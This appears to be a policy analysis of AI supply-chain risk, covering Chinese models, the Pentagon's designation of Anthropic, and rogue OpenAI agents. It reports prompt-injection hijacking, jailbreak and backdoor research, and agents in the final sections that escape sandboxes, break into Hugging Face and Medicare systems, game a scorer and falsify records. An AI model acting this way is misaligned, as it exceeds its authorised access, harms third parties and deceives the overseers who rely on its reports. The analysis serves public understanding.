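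Another concern is hacking. Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List, released a model that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are real, but a bank doesn't reduce its exposure to them by banning Chinese models from its own systems.

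The committees make a more cautious claim about hidden faults than Moolenaar did when the investigation began. He said that the models Airbnb and Anysphere used "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Seven months later, the committees found that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and says the same is presumably true of any AI system. He is right about that, though a rival state has more reason than most to exploit what evaluations miss. The report has a classified annex, as the 2012 report on Huawei did, so the committees may know more than they published.

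The comparison with Huawei helps explain how dependence spreads, but it is a poor guide to how the harm would happen. Huawei's engineers can maintain a base station after selling it, but Moonshot has no such access to a copy of Kimi on Anysphere's servers. A model is also easier to replace. The committees say this can take months, whereas the American programme to remove Huawei equipment took years just to get full funding.

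Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The company did not cite a fault in Kimi. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops the competing Grok models, so it also had a commercial reason to switch.

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to extend the DeepSeek exclusion to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, which Uren thinks is the best idea in the report. The programme would help American developers and also address the reason companies chose Chinese models.

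One group of recommendations appears under the heading "Know What Is Running". If sellers had to disclose which model a product is built on, a hospital or a power company could decide for itself whether to use the product, and an investigator who found a fault in a model would know who was using it. Disclosure would be just as useful if the faulty model were American, so the case for it does not depend on the rivalry with China. Deciding how much inherited training a seller must disclose is difficult, as in the Llama example.

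### The September advisory was about copying

The committees drew on a joint advisory that the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026. The advisory is about the copying of American models and is not an official warning that Chinese models are unsafe to use.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how six Chinese developers collected billions of tokens of output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In this case, the agencies say, the Chinese companies used proxies and shared accounts to get around American companies'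 restrictions, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies advise American developers to detect such accounts and subtly degrade the answers they receive.

The details contain at least one error. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, to train V3 and R1, DeepSeek copied from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out in August and September 2025, months after V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the release dates would still fall outside the period they give. The mistake is careless for an official accusation, but it does not refute the general charge, which American developers had also made.

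DeepSeek disputes part of the charge. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web data would have included some text written by other AI systems.

Copying harms the American developers economically. It affects users only indirectly, since a copied model may have acquired the original's skills without its safeguards. People can test whether this has happened.

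### What tests of Chinese models found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, published the most thorough public comparison in September 2025. It evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results cover the models but not DeepSeek's app or data collection.

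The evaluation used 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, so a low price per token does not always mean a low price per finished task.

Three results bear on trust.

In the hijacking tests, models acted as agents on tasks such as handling email, and the material they read contained planted malicious instructions. Agents based on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over passwords.

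When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get the models to ignore their safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's did so four times as often.

The hijacking result matters most to a government agency, because anyone who can email the agent might be able to control it. But like Huawei's messy code, the weakness suggests that the engineering was less careful, not that China planned it, and Russian or criminal hackers could exploit it too. Some American models also resist jailbreaks poorly. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. R1 blocked none of them, and Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96%.

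The slant comes from Chinese rules that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have to train or filter their models accordingly. It would matter a great deal to an analyst using a model to write about Taiwan, but very little to Airbnb if it used one to handle refund requests.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat most of the tests, so the figures are easier to check than anything the public learned about Huawei or Kaspersky. The figures are more than a year old, however, and newer models have replaced the ones CAISI tested. NIST's finding about Zhipu is more recent, but it concerns how capable a model is, not whose interests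 it serves.

### Worse code for Tibet

In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published an experiment that comes closer to a test of loyalty. Its researchers asked R1 to write programs and varied only the description of the customer. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions and ran each prompt five times. They ran the open-weight model themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results.

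R1's programs had security vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. In one example, the researchers asked for an app for a Uyghur community, and R1 produced one that left users' data open to anyone. It made no comparably severe mistakes in an app for a football fan club.

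When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing has banned, R1 refused about 45% of the time. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning first and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike called this an intrinsic kill switch. The term overstates the case, because nobody operates it from outside, but the refusals do mean that a restriction can remain in the weights after the user has cut every connection to China.

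The increase for Tibet calls for some caution, because among 121 descriptions a few would come out well above average by chance, and CrowdStrike highlighted one of the highest. The refusals are harder to attribute to chance.

CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had given the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected its unrelated work. It did not think that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to sabotage Tibetans. CrowdStrike's explanation is only a hypothesis, but other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave elsewhere. If the explanation is right, Chinese law caused the flaw, though no official ordered it and DeepSeek may not have known about it. Finding the flaw required testing the model, although a check on the company's ownership could have raised the suspicion.

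### Hidden triggers

A developer could also plant a flaw on purpose. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, then put them through standard safety training. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple trigger stayed roughly constant as models grew. An outsider might therefore be able to plant a trigger in a model, including an American one, by putting text on the web for developers to collect.

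Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a trigger. Suppose it is one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are

10,000⁵ = 10²⁰

such sequences, and a tester who tried a million of them every second would need about three million years to get through them all.

Researchers have had more success by looking inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic could tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, at least in models that its own researchers had tampered with. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that recovered triggers from small and medium-sized models, also with known tampering. These methods make the problem look less hopeless than it did after the earlier result about safety training. Nobody has shown that they would catch tampering by a competent intelligence service that knew about them.

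The scanner needs a model's weights, so an American company can scan China's Qwen for triggers but can't scan a closed American model. For the closed model, it has to rely on the developer.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a major Chinese model contains a deliberately planted trigger. As with Huawei, the lack of a finding makes a trigger less likely only to the extent that the search could have found one.

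### What the defenders of these models reply

DeepSeek did not comment on the American order. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said Beijing would protect its companies' lawful interests and opposed stretching the idea of national security, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). In February 2025 the ministry had said China never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. This statement offers little reassurance, because the 2017 intelligence law makes it legal for the agencies to demand help.

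DeepSeek conceded part of the safety criticism in its *Nature* paper. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model's, and said the filters on its own service made R1 much safer. People who download the weights have to add filters themselves.

Companies that use open models make a more practical argument. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". A company can retrain an open model to correct behavior the company dislikes. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 using about 300 topics that Beijing censors, and its version answered questions about Tiananmen Square. Retraining works for faults that someone has noticed, but the Anthropic experiment suggests that it may not remove a hidden trigger.

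DoorDash's approach depends less on finding faults. It treats all of a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted, including any action the model proposes, and uses several overlapping safeguards. Uren thinks organisations should apply this zero-trust idea to AI wherever a model was made. It costs more than banning one country's products, but it would also limit the damage from an American model that misbehaved.

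### China's limits on American AI

China has restricted American chatbots more than the United States has restricted Chinese ones. The US government has not banned private use of DeepSeek, while ordinary users in China cannot reach ChatGPT without getting around the country's internet filters. In February 2023, Chinese regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group, two of the country's largest technology companies, not to offer access to ChatGPT.

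Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to register generative AI services that can influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The CAC, the regulator that summoned Nvidia, can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Apple, which uses ChatGPT in its phones elsewhere, looked for a Chinese partner for AI features in China.

The technical standard behind the registration tests how a model behaves. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering political content, discrimination and other risks, and developers must show that their model refuses almost all the questions it should refuse. Chinese models have to pass as well. Washington does not require this kind of testing from American developers, although much of what the CAC checks is political obedience.

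American companies have also kept their models out of China. OpenAI cut off Chinese developers' access in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. It is hard to tell how much further Beijing would have gone in restricting American models if their makers had tried to sell them there.

China's latest measure, a draft published in October 2026, the week before the DeepSeek order became public, would limit exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Infostart. Beijing may therefore stop the best Chinese models from leaving the country at a time when American lawmakers want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems.

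## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a supply-chain ban over a model's built-in limits

Almost five months before Homeland Security signed its order against DeepSeek, the Pentagon used the same Act against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to the company's limits on what Claude could do. Its case did not depend on any foreign government having influence over Anthropic.

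### Two conditions in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

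Military users got Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control a lethal weapon by itself. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey it would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

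The department had a reasonable case too. An army needs to know that its tools will work during an operation, and elected governments don't normally let suppliers decide which lawful operations to support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

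An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, citing press reports that Anthropic put in the court record. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not point to anything the company had done to stop the operation. Still, a commander wouldn't want a supplier raising such questions during a raid.

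On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

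Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March.

### What officials feared from Claude's training

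Michael explained the department's reasoning in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Government lawyers later argued that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change Claude before delivering it so that it followed the company's own "moral and policy judgments".

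The claim about wartime interference failed in the litigation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands over the model, it cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

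The worry about training is harder to dismiss, because nobody can read a model's values from its weights and tests can miss a hidden trigger. But the same is true of every other developer's models. The department singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company, and the memo mostly attributed that distrust to the company's public statements.

These fears were about what people at Anthropic might do. The memo mentioned "drift", but Michael used the word to mean that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Officials did not base the ban on the possibility that Claude had picked up goals Anthropic never intended. Lin did, however, list as undisputed that models can diverge from their trainers' goals and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

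The department had considered something close to this danger and accepted it. In its AI strategy of 9 January, quoted in the forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian*, it wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Congress drafted the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the 2018 FASCSA. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the key words of that law's definition.

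| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court that ruled on it | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost, 25 September 2026 |

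The lists are nearly identical, and the case depended on the words that differ. Someone who subverts a system is working against its owner, but someone who manipulates it may only be adjusting it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", the last verb in section 4713, takes its meaning from the others, so the law covers only people with bad motives.

### San Francisco: an open refusal is not sabotage

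Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The department's 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Lin saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She wrote that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and argued in public.

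She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared a saboteur. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote "we are very close here". By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities. The email and the discussions are good evidence that the department did not believe its strongest claims. The department could still have had a real concern, because a government might want Mythos to find software flaws but not want Claude in a weapon that has to fire on command.

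The department had also skipped steps that the law required. Its records contained no discussion of milder measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the department, like any customer, could still choose another supplier.

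### Washington: what the supplier does, not why

The D.C. Circuit, which had upheld the Kaspersky ban in 2018, heard the challenge under section 4713 and ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority first interpreted "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which cites Anthropic's later petition. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than just a risk, according to RedState.

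He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252, unlike section 4713, requires an adversary.

The majority then explained why this was dangerous. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic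 Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

Some of this evidence is thin. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. In the refusal Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which had stricter limits than Claude Gov.

The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the two conditions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the department's systems. The majority considered what Anthropic might train into Claude. Both can be right, because the version of Claude the department already has might do a task that the next version refuses.

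On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Hegseth had declared the matter urgent and acted before hearing from Anthropic, but the judges were satisfied that the company received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026), dissented. She wrote that a contractor who is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In her view, Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, but the majority had left contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's terms and being called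 a national security threat.

The majority has the better argument about "any person", since Congress could easily have written "adversary" again. Its reading of "manipulate" is less convincing because it is so broad. It would also cover a company that sells software for 100 users and blocks the 101st, since that company has deliberately controlled how its product works. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but judges rarely question that finding.

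### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

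The government opposed the request to rehear Anthropic's case on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

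For now the ban covers the Pentagon and its contractors' defence work, and other agencies may still buy Claude. The ban did not take effect all at once, and the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms of service forbade battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. The two may have been describing different versions of the terms. Michael was now objecting to an open refusal, whereas in his March memo he had written about hidden biases and backdoors.

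### A limit someone chose and a goal no one chose

Anthropic chose its two limits and told the Pentagon about them, so officials who disliked the limits could plan around them or buy from another company. A developer cannot warn customers about a goal in its model that it did not choose and has not noticed.

Suppose two companies each build a model to help defend a base against drones. The first company trains its model never to fire without a person's approval, and says so in the manual. The second company wants its model to fire whenever it detects an attack, but the training penalizes false alarms so the model learns to avoid them, even when that means ignoring a real drone in a blurry image. The test images are all clear, so the model passes. Either model might fail to fire at a drone one night, but only the first company's customer would have known to keep someone awake to approve the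 shot.

The majority's reading clearly covers the first model. There are several reasons to think that it would cover the second as well:

- "Any person" includes an American developer, and good intentions are no defence.
- The second company arranged the training that produced the goal. If training a model counts as manipulating its design, the law might apply whatever the training produces.
- The danger that worried the majority was a defence system failing when the military needs it, and the cause makes little difference to the people on the base.
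- At the May hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply better to an unintended goal than to a published limit.

There is also a good case that it would not. The majority held that a supplier's motive is irrelevant, but motive is different from intention. Anthropic intended Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons, while the second company did not intend its model to ignore drones. "Arrange, operate, or control" describes things people do on purpose, and it would be odd to say a company controls a goal it has never noticed. The model itself pursues the goal, but a model is not a "person" in the ordinary legal sense.

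A court would also worry that treating an unintended result of design work as manipulation leaves no clear limit. Every programming mistake would count too, and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 would have made the company a supply-chain risk. Since no developer can rule out unintended goals, the department could exclude any AI company it chose. The government admitted that Claude was no worse in this respect than its competitors.

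The second argument seems stronger when the developer doesn't know about the problem, but the answer probably changes once it finds out. If the second company discovers the problem and sells the model without telling the customer, it has made a choice, and the majority would not care why. Even Henderson might agree, because she was defending companies that are honest about their restrictions. If a spy had planted a hidden trigger, the case would be easier, because a person would have sabotaged the product.

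Section 3252 would be less useful against unintended goals. Lin reads it as requiring an adversary who acts covertly, which would exclude a developer that makes an honest mistake. A model that conceals its goal acts covertly in some sense, but Congress wrote the law with people in mind.

These arguments might matter less in practice, because the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the secretary's judgement about national security. If he excluded a model because tests had shown it deceiving its users, the same judges would probably find grounds to uphold the decision. But neither law requires him to look for such behaviour or to act when someone finds it.

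The Pentagon's allies have come close to using this kind of danger as an argument. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threats advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). It is fair to hold a company to its own warnings, but Amodei had said he was keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons because it was unreliable, and the department wanted that limit removed.

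The majority's approach may also discourage openness. Anthropic's published restrictions, and its admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, helped the department win. A developer that tests its models for unintended goals and reports the results could give the government the same kind of evidence, a risk it would avoid by not testing.

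## AI systems that act against instructions: how governments have responded

While the Pentagon was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. (An agent is a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.) The Pentagon had worried about what people at Anthropic might do to Claude, but the officials who dealt with the break-ins had no foreign government or disloyal employee to suspect.

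### The July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and obtained credentials, some internal data and private code. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

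OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

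The investigators' evidence is far better than any the public ever had about Huawei or Kaspersky, because they could read the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. But it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company set the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no fee, but they admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They also had far too much material to read in six days on site, so they left much of the analysis to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

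Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report says that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

### What the agents were after

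Both reports trace the attack back to the test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct strings without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and took it to mean that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were searching for solutions. Under either explanation, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version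 of the scorer never made that check. Adrien Carreira, who helped reconstruct the attack for Hugging Face, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI also found that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. These findings help explain the agents' aims, but they won't reassure an inspector who must rely on the same records. The investigators found false outputs that were small, obvious trials, and could not rule out more convincing ones.

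Whether the agents had goals of their own depends on the definition. Fooling the scorer qualifies if the phrase covers any aim that neither the developer nor the user intended, and OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned. But the phrase also suggests a lasting purpose carried from one task to the next, and neither report shows that. The agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's training records also suggest an ordinary explanation. Models had sometimes earned rewards during training for cheating and for probing the systems around them, which made them do it more.

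The agents came closest to having an independent goal during the attack, when, according to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Agents that gather access because it might be useful later are more worrying than agents that cheat in a test. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody has established how far the behaviour would have gone. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

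### A Medicare website and a Chinese model

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

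OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion on 19 September.

In September, OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

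Chinese models can also act against instructions. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column, credits a similar finding about Kimi K3 to an American firm, Frontier Security, and it is unclear whether this was the same event. Bypassing a sandbox is less serious than breaking into another organisation's systems, but it means a buyer could not avoid this kind of behaviour by choosing models from only one of the two countries.

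### Inquiries, an apology and a voluntary accord

In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On September 30th an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

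On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Earlier that month Trump had called fears about AI "all a hoax" at a technology conference, though he also said "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

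In November his AI task force discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. It also considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The administration has not announced any mandatory reporting. The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures with the aim of real regulation. The most forceful American action so far is a lawsuit by California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, seeking damages and an order to stop the conduct. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which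 is more than the company has disclosed publicly. According to KPBS, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology. He said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the government was also looking into whether OpenAI had broken existing law.

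On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. With such a channel, the governments treat an escaped agent as a shared danger, which neither had done with routers or chips, but the channel does not oblige either of them to restrict anything.

No government appears to have excluded OpenAI's products because of these incidents. OpenAI itself took the strictest measures against the prototype, deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting its own researchers' access to it.

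### How Beijing described it

Chinese coverage of the attack focused at first on rivalry with the United States. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to analyse the attack after American models refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. On 23 July the state-run Global Times published Chen, Tao and Chen's (2026) *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, which complained of Western prejudice against Chinese AI. The official news agency Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". This was an exaggeration because, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face seems to have used the model mostly after the attack, to work out what had happened.

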